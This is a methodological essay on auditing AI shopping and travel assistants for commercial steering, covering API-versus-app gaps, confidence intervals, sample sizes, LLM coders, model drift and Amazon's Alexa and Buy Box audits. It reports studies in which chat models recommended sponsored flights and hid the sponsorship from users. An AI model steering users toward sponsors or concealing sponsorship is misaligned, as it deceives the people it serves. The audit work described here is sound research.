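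Counting brands instead of products reduces this problem. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) cites a brand overlap of 0.50 to 0.61 when the same request is repeated within a day. Naming differences can't explain the whole gap between that and ChatGPT's 0.178, because two different phones from one maker count as the same brand.

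Two answers can have a low overlap even when their top pick is the same. If both put the same tent first but list entirely different runners-up, three each, they share one product out of seven, for an index of 0.14. A user who took the first suggestion would still have bought the same tent both times. An auditor of single picks should record the top product separately and give each product one standard name before comparing answers.

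Even so, the repeats serve the same purpose as the control accounts of 2013. ChatGPT's repeated answers had about as much in common with each other as with those of AI Overviews. An auditor who asked each service once and got different phones therefore couldn't safely conclude that the two companies favour different brands, because a second answer from ChatGPT would probably have differed from the first by about as much.

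The difference in tone, 79% against 7%, is much too large to be noise, since ChatGPT's use of the first person changed between repeats for only 21% of questions. The products ChatGPT recommends vary a lot between requests, but it fairly consistently presents one of them as a personal choice.

### Why an API answer can differ from the app

When asked the same question moments apart, the ChatGPT website and API shared on average 12.0% of their source websites, and 60.9% of the pairs of answers shared none. For Gemini, the figures were 14.8% and 43.4%. Random variation explains only part of this difference, because repeats through the same ChatGPT channel overlapped more, even hours apart. Two repeats on the website shared 26.0% of their sources, and two through the API shared 37.9%.

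The kinds of source differed too. ChatGPT's API showed manufacturers' sites more often than its website did, and technology magazines less often. An auditor who used only the API could overstate how much of manufacturers' own material consumers see. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to display YouTube. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared only the sources in this way, so their results don't show how far the recommended products differ.

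Tests of other behaviour suggest that answers can also differ between the website and the API. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions from nine standard tests to seven chatbots through both, with web search switched off where possible. The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and their correctness was 2.1 points more consistent between repeats. Some comparisons between models reversed. On one reasoning test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but finished slightly behind it on the website. An auditor who uses APIs to compare an agent with its unaffiliated rivals could therefore get the order wrong.

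Auditors can't apply a standard correction to API results, because the API doesn't always differ from the website in the same direction. Kirgis and colleagues graded harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, and found nearly twice as much of it from ChatGPT-4o through the API as on the website. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website produced more of the harmful behaviour. OpenAI had offered both API models specifically so that people could evaluate how the ChatGPT website behaves.

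Such a gap can have several causes. Suppose the travel assistant names its partner chain in 35% of answers in the app and in 27% through the API. The extra eight points could come from a commercial rule that exists only in the app, or from a different model, hidden instructions, another search tool or a different estimate of the user's location. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues chose the API models that seemed closest to those on the websites, but the logged-out ChatGPT page doesn't show which model it uses. When they asked the chatbot, it named the model they were using in the API, but they couldn't verify the answer.

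Wang and colleagues tried to make the API match the website by adding circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the API about as inconsistent as the website, but the average accuracy gap between the two, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Varying the API's settings for randomness and length of reasoning didn't explain the gap either. Outsiders can't test the remaining explanations, such as an undisclosed difference in the model. The API is therefore a poor substitute for the interface, but the gap between them is not evidence of steering.

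### What the API is still good for

An API lets the auditor run many queries with fixed settings and see more of the steps before the answer. Jack and colleagues made about 37,000 API runs with 215 commercial prompts. They work at a company called Unusual and use the results to give brands marketing advice, so their interpretation deserves some caution, but the design is useful. For each prompt, they could see whether a brand was missing from both the search results and the answer, appeared only in the search results, appeared in the answer without an endorsement, or was recommended. In one configuration, market leaders appeared in 77% of relevant queries and regional brands in 3%. About half of the specialist and regional brands appeared in no run. An auditor who saw only the final picks couldn't tell whether an agent had found those brands and rejected them or had never found them.

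Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues obtained similar data from ChatGPT, whose API returned an average of 37 pages from web search per question and cited about three. The returned pages are the closest thing outsiders have to a record of the choice set, although they don't show which pages influenced the answer.

The API also allows experiments that a consumer website rules out. *The Popular Get More Popular* switched web search on and off, which helps to distinguish what a model recommends from memory and what it finds online. Some of the APIs it used also return the system's successive searches in order. Jack and colleagues replaced the provider's search tool with another. The recommendations made with the two tools had an overlap of 0.83 for market leaders and about 0.50 for regional brands, though the regional sample was small. If this result holds, the choice of search supplier matters most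 for the least famous sellers.

Some people receive API answers without knowing it. For example, if a travel company builds an assistant on OpenAI's model, its customers get answers from the API. An auditor who knows the company's settings can test that assistant through the API.

### Blocking, terms of service and cost

Companies try to keep automated programs off their consumer websites, and an auditor's script can look like a spammer's. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a version of a browser-automation tool better suited to scraping and rotated between household internet connections from one request to the next. Limits on scraping still restricted them to a small part of ConsumerQ. Wang and colleagues capped their collection at 150 queries per three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit, to reduce the load on the companies' servers and avoid bot detection.

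Wang and colleagues also warn that terms of service may forbid browser automation even for research. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues warned that scraping could violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which criminalises unauthorised access to computers. They also noted that some scholarly associations expected researchers to obey a platform's terms, so an auditor might collect good data and then struggle to publish it. Their legal reading is twelve years old and covers only the United States, so an auditor needs current advice for the countries involved. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers are supposed to get access to some company data, but auditors still need to see what consumers see.

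Hired testers avoid some of these problems but are slow. For the website half of their study, Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste messages into ChatGPT by hand for 28 conversations of 20 turns each, or 560 messages. Many audits would need more than that for a single comparison. Automation is faster, but at the pace Wang and colleagues set, 37,000 requests would still take about a month.

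A sensible compromise is to first send a few hundred matched requests through both the interface and the API. If the partner chain appears at similar rates in both sets of answers, the auditor can run the larger experiments through the API and recheck the interface periodically, since the company can change either one without notice. If the rates differ, the auditor needs interface answers for any claim about consumers, even if they take a long time to collect.

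## Turning repeated answers into choice rates

If someone asks the travel assistant three times for a quiet hotel in Lisbon, it may name a chain hotel, then an independent one, then the chain hotel again. Each answer is one draw from a distribution, and none is the assistant's "real" answer. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) compares auditing to rolling a die many times to find out whether it is fair.

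In a hotel audit, the probability that the assistant names a given chain varies from request to request. It may name the chain in 90% of replies for a city where the chain owns the only quiet hotel, and in 5% for another city. The choice rate is the average of these probabilities over the requests that travellers make. Chance therefore affects the measured rate in two ways, through which requests the auditor happened to send and which replies the assistant happened to give.

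### An interval for the choice rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for tests of AI models, and the same reasoning works for picks. The result for request *i* is

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here *xᵢ* is the rate at which the assistant would name the chain if the auditor could repeat the request forever, and *εᵢ* is the random error from collecting a limited number of replies. Repeating a request reduces this error, but only adding different requests can average out the differences between requests.

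Suppose the auditor sends 200 requests five times each, and the assistant names the chain in 350 of the 1,000 replies. If these were 1,000 independent observations, the 95% confidence interval would run from 32% to 38%. That is too narrow for a claim about travellers in general, because five replies about Lisbon contain less information than one reply about each of five cities. The auditor should treat the request as the unit, work out the chain's share of the replies to each one, *p̂ᵢ*, and use those *N* = 200 shares:

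$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat p_i \qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(\hat p_i-\hat p)^2}{N(N-1)}}$$

The 95% interval is *p̂* ± 1.96 × *SE*. If the shares differ a lot between requests, the interval might run from 30% to 40%.

The right interval also depends on whether the claim covers only the sampled requests or new ones too. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Intervals that pooled all the runs were about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 alone. In the hotel example, an auditor describing only the 200 sampled requests could report roughly 33% to 37%. Most audits are meant to describe what users in general receive, so they need the wider interval.

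Sometimes the independent unit is larger than a request. Three wordings of the same Lisbon question, or its translations, form one unit. On a maths test with 250 questions in ten languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. A bootstrap, in which software repeatedly redraws the sample at random and recalculates the result, is an alternative to the formula. In their audit of code-writing models, *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) redrew whole prompts 10,000 times, keeping all the replies to each prompt together.

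### How many answers a comparison needs

Before collecting answers, the auditor should decide the smallest shift worth detecting. Suppose the benchmark is 20% and the auditor wants to notice if the assistant names the chain 30% of the time. *Power* is the probability that the audit will detect a shift of that size if it exists. A common choice is 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no shift.

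If the benchmark comes from the replies of unaffiliated agents, the audit has two groups of replies, or arms. The number of independent replies each arm needs is

$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two rates are *p₁* = 0.30 and *p₂* = 0.20, and their average is *p̄* = 0.25. *z* is 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for 80% power. The numerator is (1.96 × 0.612 + 0.84 × 0.608)² = 2.93, and dividing it by 0.10² gives about 293 replies per arm. Smaller shifts require many more replies, with about 1,094 per arm needed to tell 25% from 20%.

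If the auditor knows the 20% exactly, for example from a full count of the suitable hotels, only the audited assistant's replies are uncertain:

$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

With *p₀* = 0.20, this gives (0.784 + 0.386)² ÷ 0.01, or about 137 replies.

Both figures assume one reply per request. With *R* replies to each, the auditor multiplies the number of replies by the *design effect*:

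$$D = 1+(R-1)\rho$$

The correlation *ρ* is 0 if two replies to the same request are no more alike than replies to different requests, and 1 if the assistant always gives the same reply to the same request. With five replies per request and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Each arm then needs about 880 replies, from 176 requests.

The correlation could well be higher than 0.5. Zhou and colleagues measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.744, although they were scoring whether code worked. At 0.744, the hotel audit would need 234 requests and 1,170 replies per arm. In *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked Google's Gemini 54 questions about business software three times each and tracked four brands per question. In 200 of the 216 combinations of question and brand, either all three answers named the brand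 or none did.

No single number of repeats suits every audit. *The Dice Roll Method* rates, from 0 to 1, how reliably five runs tell questions apart by the number of brands in the answers. Reliability was 0.96 for 250 different questions. For five versions of one question about gifts, it was 0.27, with an interval from 0 to 0.52, which is too wide to suggest any number of runs. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the protocol, now recommends calculating the number from a pilot. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three runs per problem were enough for a useful pilot.

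Repeats are an inefficient way to gain precision. A hotel auditor could replace the 880 replies with 293, each to a different request, and get the same power. But finding and checking a realistic request takes work, while another reply may cost a few cents. The cheapest number of repeats, adapted from a formula by Zhou and colleagues, is

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\times\frac{\text{cost of a new request}}{\text{cost of a reply}}}$$

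Five repeats per request are best when replies to the same request have a correlation of 0.5 and adding a new request takes as much effort as collecting 25 replies. Even when new requests take little effort, the auditor should repeat some of them, because a single reply can't show how much the assistant's answers to a request vary.

Sending the same requests to both agents reduces the number of requests needed by much more. Both agents choose the chain more often in some cities than in others, and subtracting one agent's rate from the other's for each request removes those shared differences. By Miller's formula for paired comparisons, the hotel audit needs about 103 requests instead of 176 if the two agents' underlying rates have a correlation of 0.5 across requests.

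Miller advises auditors who use an API not to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are, because lowering it changes the behaviour under study. If the assistant names the chain in 40% of replies to a request and one rival in the other 60%, it may name the rival every time at the lowest temperature. The auditor would then record a rate of zero for the chain, although two in five users are offered it.

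### Rare steering and long lists of brands

Some steering is easy to recognise but rare. Suppose the auditor looks for replies that name one of the chain's hotels above the user's price limit, and finds none in 300 independent replies. The true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean replies in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, after *n* independent replies with no cases, the upper limit with 95% confidence is

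$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

An assistant with a million hotel requests a month could therefore steer 10,000 of them and still pass. The limit is higher if the replies are not independent. With five replies to each of 60 requests and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 replies provide about as much information as 100 independent ones, so the limit is closer to 3%. If steering occurs in only one request out of fifty, a random sample of 60 has about a 30% chance of including no such request, no matter how often the auditor repeats each one.

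Errors in labeling replies matter more when the outcome is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a study of rule-breaking posts, finds that false positives dominate the error in the measured rate when violations are rare. If 1% of replies break the price limit, and the software flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others, the auditor will measure a rate of 2.9%. A person should therefore read every flagged reply when the expected rate is this low.

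An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular brand may test every brand in the replies. With 100 brands, no steering and a 5% risk of a false positive in each test, about five brands will look favoured by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This stricter threshold requires more replies, so for 20 brands the hotel comparison would need about 560 per arm instead of 293.

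Catal and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05 ÷ *m*, and flags that result and all those before it. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The thresholds for the first four ranks are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure flags two brands. An uncorrected analysis would flag four, and the Bonferroni correction would flag one.

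An auditor who decided before collecting the data to test only the partner chain doesn't need to correct for testing multiple brands. But trying several benchmarks and reporting the one with the largest gap is also multiple testing, even if each comparison looks like a single test.

### Deciding what each reply picked

All of these formulas assume that the auditor has already recorded each reply as a single pick. That pick depends first on how the auditor asks. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models short questions about 42 kinds of product. When told to name a running shoe brand, the models usually said Nike. When asked for recommendations and then asked to pick from them, they usually chose Brooks. The most common brand differed between these two tasks in 26 of the 42 categories, so asking an assistant to name a hotel chain does not measure what it recommends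 to a traveller.

Taking the first option in a reply as the pick is also unreliable. In Parikh's study, when a model's recommendations included the brand it had named in the simpler task, it listed that brand first 60% of the time but then picked it only 37% of the time. Parikh instead recorded the brand that the model committed to in its reply. A list, a refusal or a question to the user counted as no pick, as in 17% of the two-step conversations.

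The hotel auditor could use the following rules, fixed before anyone looks at the results. The hotels are invented.

| Reply | Code |
|---|---|
| "Book the Alder." | Alder |
| "The Alder, or the Birch if it's full." | Alder, with the Birch as runner-up |
| "Either the Alder or the Birch would be perfect." | Half a pick each |
| Four hotels, no favourite | No pick: list |
| "Do you mind stairs?" | No pick: question |
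| "I can't recommend hotels." | No pick: refusal |
| Empty reply | Technical failure |

The half picks follow Catal and colleagues, who credit each company with 1/*k* when a piece of code uses the services of *k* companies. This works well for code because the program uses every service counted. For a list of four hotels, the same method would give the chain a quarter of a pick even though the assistant had left the choice to the user. It would also give runners-up undeserved credit unless the rules exclude them.

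Replies without a pick can make two agents appear to favor a hotel chain differently when they don't. Suppose that the travel assistant and an unaffiliated agent both name the chain in 35% of the replies that name a hotel, but the travel assistant names a hotel in 85% of its replies and the unaffiliated agent in 60%. The chain then appears in 30% of all the travel assistant's replies and 21% of the unaffiliated agent's. The auditor should report the chain's share both of all replies and of replies that name a hotel. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) similarly reports how often three systems agree on a top brand across all questions (counting a missing top brand as disagreement), across questions that every system answered, and across questions where all three had a top brand.

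Inconsistent names can also distort a choice rate. A chain may own hotels under ten brands, and a reply may use an old name or give only the street. If auditors miss one of these names, they lower the chain's rate, and if they list the chain's names more completely than its rivals', the chain will seem favoured.

### Checking a model that codes the replies

Many auditors use a language model to code the answers, and its mistakes affect the choice rate. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tests how much such mistakes affect research conclusions, using 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 social science tasks. Even the best models led to a wrong statistical conclusion about 31% of the time. A researcher could also have produced a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect by choosing among ordinary models and prompts. An auditor should therefore choose the coding model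 and prompt before seeing which ones make the company look worse.

To check the coder, people label a random sample of replies without knowing which agent wrote them. Two people should label the same replies independently, because if they can't agree on the pick, the rules need work. The auditor can then calculate the coder's sensitivity, *q₁*, which is the share of real chain picks that it records as chain picks, and its specificity, *q₀*, the share of other replies that it correctly records as something else. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula to correct the measured rate *p̂*:

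$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If the coder reports a rate of 35%, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, the corrected rate is 0.25 ÷ 0.85, or 29%. Coding error therefore accounts for over a third of the gap between 35% and a 20% benchmark. The confidence interval must also allow for uncertainty about the coder's sensitivity and specificity. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a rather poor coder, it took about 200 human labels to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited replies.

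Having a model code the same answer repeatedly does not replace human labels, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Testing coding rules on the same sample used to improve them also overstates their accuracy. Catal and colleagues had two people label 400 pieces of code, refined their software with the agreed labels, and then found that it matched 99.5% of those labels. The software would probably do a little worse on code that had not been used to refine it.

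An automatic coder can be accurate overall and still bias a comparison between prompts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines models' answers to questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. An automatic coder marked the answers that made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was high, at 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. With only 48 answers per prompt, part of that spread may be chance. In a larger check on 300 matched cases, a 9.3-point difference between two prompts shrank to 2.3 points under a second coder, and its interval then included zero. The second coder was also a language model, so the smaller figure isn't certain to be correct.

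The same thing could happen in the hotel audit. If the travel assistant regularly mentions its partner chain as a runner-up, the automated coder has more chances to mistake that chain for the pick than it does with other agents' replies. The auditor should therefore check the coder separately in each arm. For an audit of this size, it may be easier to have a person code the replies instead. At 30 seconds per reply, one person could code both arms, with 880 replies each, in about 15 hours.

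### Three coding failures without an error message

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier study of whether chat models recommend sponsored flights, using only the study's written description. Three coding faults in their first version badly distorted the results without causing any visible error.

| Fault | What happened | First result | Original study |
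|---|---|---|---|
| The coding model had a limit of 64 tokens (short pieces of text) | It used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the software labelled every reply "unclear" | Models recommended the sponsored flight in 4.7% of replies | About 65% |
| The software looked for answers in the wrong field | It stored some models' replies as empty and never coded them | Models seemed to bring up the sponsored flight too rarely, by tens of percentage points | No exact figure given |
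| The coding model saw the chat model's private reasoning | It found the word "sponsoring" there and concluded that the user knew about the sponsorship | Models hid the sponsorship in 3% of cases | About 96% |

The first fault produced a gap of about 60 points and the third a gap of about 93. The original study tested mostly different models, so its figures indicate what Maier and colleagues expected, not the correct values for the same replies. All three faults made the models look better than they were, so an auditor hoping to clear a company might have had no reason to look further.

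After fixing the faults, Maier and colleagues had three models code the same 1,000 replies. GPT-4o coded 47% of them as recommending the sponsored flight, gpt-oss-120b 65% and GPT-4o mini 71%. The choice of coder alone changed the rate by 24 points, more than twice the shift the hotel audit is designed to detect. The coders disagreed far less when the replies were clear. When the user had first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate was below 2% with all three.

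Żatuchin corrected a different kind of silent error in *The Dice Roll Method*. In the first version, part of the analysis program replaced the real data with synthetic data, and one test used a field that counted occurrences of the word "Research". Żatuchin withdrew the recommended numbers of runs, which came from the synthetic data.

A few simple checks would catch most of these problems. The auditor can run invented replies with known picks through the whole process and check whether it produces the right rate. Counting empty and "unclear" replies separately for each agent would have exposed the first two faults immediately. The third is harder to spot because the labels look plausible, so someone has to compare a sample of them with the text that users saw.

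### When the agent changes during the audit

The distribution can change while the auditor is still collecting replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that a company might train a deployed model further, compress it to save computing power, or edit its hidden instructions. Users may not hear about these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a project that checked 189 model APIs every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the APIs. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details.

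A change of model can alter an agent's picks even if nobody's commercial interests have changed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that products' market shares were very different when different models chose from the same set.

Interleaving requests to different agents, as in the matched website and API requests of September 2026, keeps outside events such as new hotel rankings from looking like a difference between the agents. In the forecasting study, Żatuchin alternated between two Gemini models in the same hours. The larger model's earlier answers predicted its own next answers well, but the squared error was three times as large for the smaller model's answers. Because the timing was the same, a change between the two collection dates can't explain the difference.

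To find out whether an agent has changed, which interleaving alone doesn't reveal, the auditor repeats a fixed set of requests at intervals and checks whether replies from different weeks differ more than replies from the same day. Żatuchin's results over 52 days were reassuring. Between successive rounds, 94.5% to 97.5% of the combinations in which Gemini had always or never named a brand stayed the same, and none switched from always to never or back. Brands that appeared only some of the time varied more. ClickUp, a project management tool, appeared in 69% of the relevant answers in October and 59% in November. Gemini rarely searched the web in these rounds, and the study counted any mention of a brand, so single picks from an agent that does search could be less stable.

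Other comparisons have shown much larger shifts. The original sponsorship study implied that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time, while Maier and colleagues found 45%. They think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model it offered as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also coded the replies in both studies, so a change in how it coded them could explain some of the drop. Auditors can rule this out by saving the old replies and coding them again with the current version.

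If the chain's rate falls from 35% to 27% during the hotel audit, the auditor can compare it with the chain's rate in the unaffiliated agents' replies. A similar fall there would suggest a change in prices, availability or the web. If the rate there stays the same, the change is probably in the travel assistant or in the data its company supplies. The auditor should then report the two periods separately, because the average of 31% may not describe how the assistant behaved in either one.

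## Comparing the pick with a ranked list

When a company runs both an assistant and a search page, an auditor can send the same request to both and look for the assistant's pick in the search results. If a travel assistant names a hotel that the search page ranks fourth, the auditor can see the names, prices and ratings of the three hotels ranked above it. Because both answers come from the same company, at the same time and for the same account, differences in stock, price or the user's history are unlikely to explain the gap.

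### The 2022 Alexa audit

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, made this comparison for voice shopping on Amazon's Indian site. Their software turned a search term into speech, asked an Echo Dot smart speaker to "buy me" that product, and immediately entered the same term on Amazon's desktop site, using the same account, location and delivery address. The software then collected a transcript of Alexa's reply, the details of the product Alexa put in the cart, and the details of the products in the search results.

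The researchers started with the 100 most common searches on Amazon and expanded them to 1,000 with queries from product pages and Amazon's autocomplete suggestions. They ignored sponsored results when counting positions. In 913 of the 1,000 replies, Alexa described its pick as "Amazon's Choice" or "a top result".

| Alexa's description | Replies | Pick was first in search | Pick was in the top five | Pick was not on the first page |
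|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazon's Choice" | 662 | 39% | 74% | 8% |
| "A top result" | 251 | 19% | 48% | 26% |

Alexa's pick was not the first search result for 68% of the 1,000 requests. For products that Alexa called "a top result", the figure was 81%. Of 100 people surveyed, 62% thought that phrase meant the first result, and another 33% thought it meant one of the first five. If it means one of the first five, which seems closer to ordinary English, the description was wrong about half the time. But 66 of these products were not even on the first page, so the description was wrong for them under any reasonable reading.

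Some of the mismatch could be ordinary variation in Amazon's results. The researchers repeated 100 of the searches 14 times over two weeks. On average, about eight of the top ten products stayed the same from one round to the next, and Alexa's pick matched the first result 35% of the time, close to the 32% in the main sample. One unusual day can't explain the mismatch. But the repeats don't show how often two identical searches at the same moment return the same product first. A second desktop search alongside each Alexa request would have measured that, as the duplicate accounts did in the 2013 Google study.

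A search page can put a cheap backpack, an expensive one and a popular one near the top and let the shopper choose, but Alexa has to pick one for somebody who has asked to buy a backpack. A backpack ranked fourth that ships today could be a better answer to that request than the one ranked first.

To see which product shoppers would prefer, the researchers took 30 requests for which Alexa's pick and the first search result differed. The 100 participants each compared ten pairs and together chose the first search result in 732 of the 1,000 comparisons. At least 60% of participants preferred the first search result for 22 of the 30 requests, and at least 60% preferred Alexa's pick for only two.

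This is better evidence against Alexa's picks than the mismatch alone, but the independent units are the requests, and there are only 30. A 95% interval for 22 out of 30 (73%) is about 56% to 86%. The 73% also covers only requests where the two products differed. If these 30 requests were typical of all the mismatches, participants would prefer the first search result to Alexa's pick in about half of all requests (0.68 × 0.73).

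The comparison may also have favoured the search results. Participants saw each product's title, price, average rating and number of ratings, but not its delivery time, although Amazon says that "Amazon's Choice" products are ready to ship immediately. Many participants said they trusted well-known brands and products with many ratings. Products that are high on the search page sell more and so collect more ratings, so the survey may partly reflect the past effects of the ranking it was meant to check.

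The Alexa audit didn't test whether the picks favoured Amazon's own products. In their 2024 review, Dash and colleagues say the picks might be self-preferencing, depending on who sells the products.

### Measuring the distance from the list

A pick from second place is a smaller departure from the list than one from twentieth. Dash and colleagues measured the size of the departure with a score they call exposure bias. It compares the attention a product gets as Alexa's pick, which they set at 1, with the attention it would have received in the list:

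$$\text{exposure bias} = 1-(1-p)^{r-1}$$

Here *r* is the product's place in the list, and *p* is the probability that a shopper who looks at a result clicks on it. A shopper who doesn't click moves on to the next result, so each place gets less attention than the one above. The researchers set *p* at 0.35 because a marketing article reported that 35% of Amazon shoppers click the first product.

| Place in the list | Calculation | Exposure bias |
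|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.65⁰ | 0 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.65¹ | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1 − 0.65³ | 0.73 |

The average for Alexa was 0.52. It was 0.43 for "Amazon's Choice" products and 0.68 for those described as "a top result".

These scores depend heavily on *p*. If only 20% of shoppers clicked the first product, a pick from fourth place would score 0.49 instead of 0.73. The scores are also hard to interpret without a random pick for comparison. With *p* at 0.35, a random pick from a page of 20 products would average 0.86, so Alexa, at 0.52, followed the search ranking much more closely than a random pick would.

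The researchers also sorted each page by price and found an average score of 0.87, which is about what a random pick would score. This suggests that price had little to do with Alexa's choice, though the researchers interpret the score as a sign that Alexa passed over cheaper products.

The formula also does not capture the main effect of replacing a list with a single pick. It gives the first product in the list an exposure of 1, even though the assumed click rate for that product is only 35%. An assistant that always chose the first result would therefore get a perfect score of 0, while every seller below first place would lose all exposure.

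For an audit of steering, the most serious problem is that the score doesn't reflect who benefits from the pick. A pick from fourth place scores 0.73 whether it belongs to the company's partner or to an unrelated business. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the travel company's search page puts one of the partner chain's hotels first in 102 of 300 cities (34%), and its assistant names one of them in 105 (35%). The assistant's pick differs from the first result in 180 cities, so its exposure bias could easily be high. In 103 of these cities, both hotels belong to the chain or neither does. In 40, the assistant replaces an independent hotel with one of the chain's, and in 37 it does the reverse, so the chain gains only three cities overall.

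McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, uses only the cities where the switch helps or hurts the chain:

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

With *b* = 40 and *c* = 37, *z* is 0.34, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If the counts were 60 and 17, the chain would gain 43 cities, or 14 percentage points, and *z* would be 4.9. A gap that large would arise by chance in about one audit in a million. An auditor should record who owns both the pick and the first result, and report the net gain alongside any measure of distance.

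Even this test treats the ranked list as the standard. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used a browser extension to record a panel of shoppers' Amazon searches and found that Amazon's own brands ranked higher than similar products. The boost was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gives sponsored products. In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission also accused Amazon of biasing its search results towards its own products (Reuters, *When Amazon's new AI tool answers shoppers' queries, who benefits?*, 2024). If these results are biased, an assistant that corrects the bias by skipping an overranked Amazon product will look worse on this test than one that repeats the bias.

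### Amazon's featured offer

The Buy Box, which Amazon now calls the featured offer, allows a cleaner comparison because every seller offers the same product. In *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) ran 100 popular searches in four countries over two weeks. They recorded more than 75,000 visits to product pages where at least two sellers were competing, and called each visit a contest. Amazon can't sell directly to shoppers in India, so for that country they instead counted two sellers in which Amazon held a stake.

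They also asked 50 people in each country to choose among four offers for each of 15 products. The last two columns of the table cover only those 15 products.

| Country | Contests Amazon won when it competed | Amazon's wins without the lowest price | Amazon's win rate for the surveyed products | Participants who chose Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 88% | 29% | 90% | 54% |
| United States | 86% | 26% | 92% | 21% |
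| Germany | 85% | 14% | 74% | 20% |
| France | 80% | 12% | 83% | 28% |

Overall, participants chose Amazon's offer 31% of the time, not much more than the 25% that random choice would produce. Amazon's software featured it for the same products more than 80% of the time. Amazon has told US legislators that the software reflects customers' preferences, and that it considers price, delivery speed and the seller's record but not profitability.

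The researchers selected only products for which Amazon had won without the lowest price, so participants always had a reason to choose another seller. Outside India, participants also saw blanks in place of Amazon's seller ratings, because Amazon doesn't publish any for itself. The survey therefore doesn't show that shoppers generally prefer other sellers. But it covers the cases that matter most, in which Amazon's software featured a more expensive offer from Amazon itself, and the gap was large in all four countries.

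The list of offers wasn't neutral either. When sellers use Amazon's warehouses or delivery service, Amazon can strike out bad feedback about delivery and exclude it from their scores. Appario, one of the two Indian sellers, had 87% positive feedback by Amazon's count, but 61% when the researchers included the struck-out ratings.

When participants in India saw corrected scores, the share who said they preferred one of the Amazon-linked sellers fell from 54% to 29%. When they saw Amazon's own scores but not the number of ratings each seller had received, the share was 15%. An auditor who uses people's choices as the benchmark for an agent therefore has to decide which facts to show them, and that decision can change the benchmark by more than 25 percentage points.

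### Amazon's newer assistant

In 2022, Alexa chose products without the kind of language model that today's assistants use. Amazon has since built a shopping assistant on several such models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Amazon called it Rufus until May 2026, when it became Alexa for Shopping. Shoppers can now ask it questions in the main search bar, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

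The most detailed figures on how the Amazon AI's picks compare with search results come from Autopilotbrand, a vendor that sells AI optimisation to brands and so benefits if they believe a high search rank is no longer enough. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports the results, which cover 1,963 requests and 12,810 recommendations from May and June 2026. About 64% of the recommended products were outside the top ten unpaid search results, and 41% were not on the results page at all.

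Those percentages cover up to ten options per request, because Autopilotbrand's staff kept asking for more. The later options matched the search page less often. MerchantSpring's *The Third Shelf* (2026) reports that the assistant's first recommendation was in the top ten about 55% of the time, and its eighth about 18%. A single pick would therefore fall outside the top ten about 45% of the time, not 64%.

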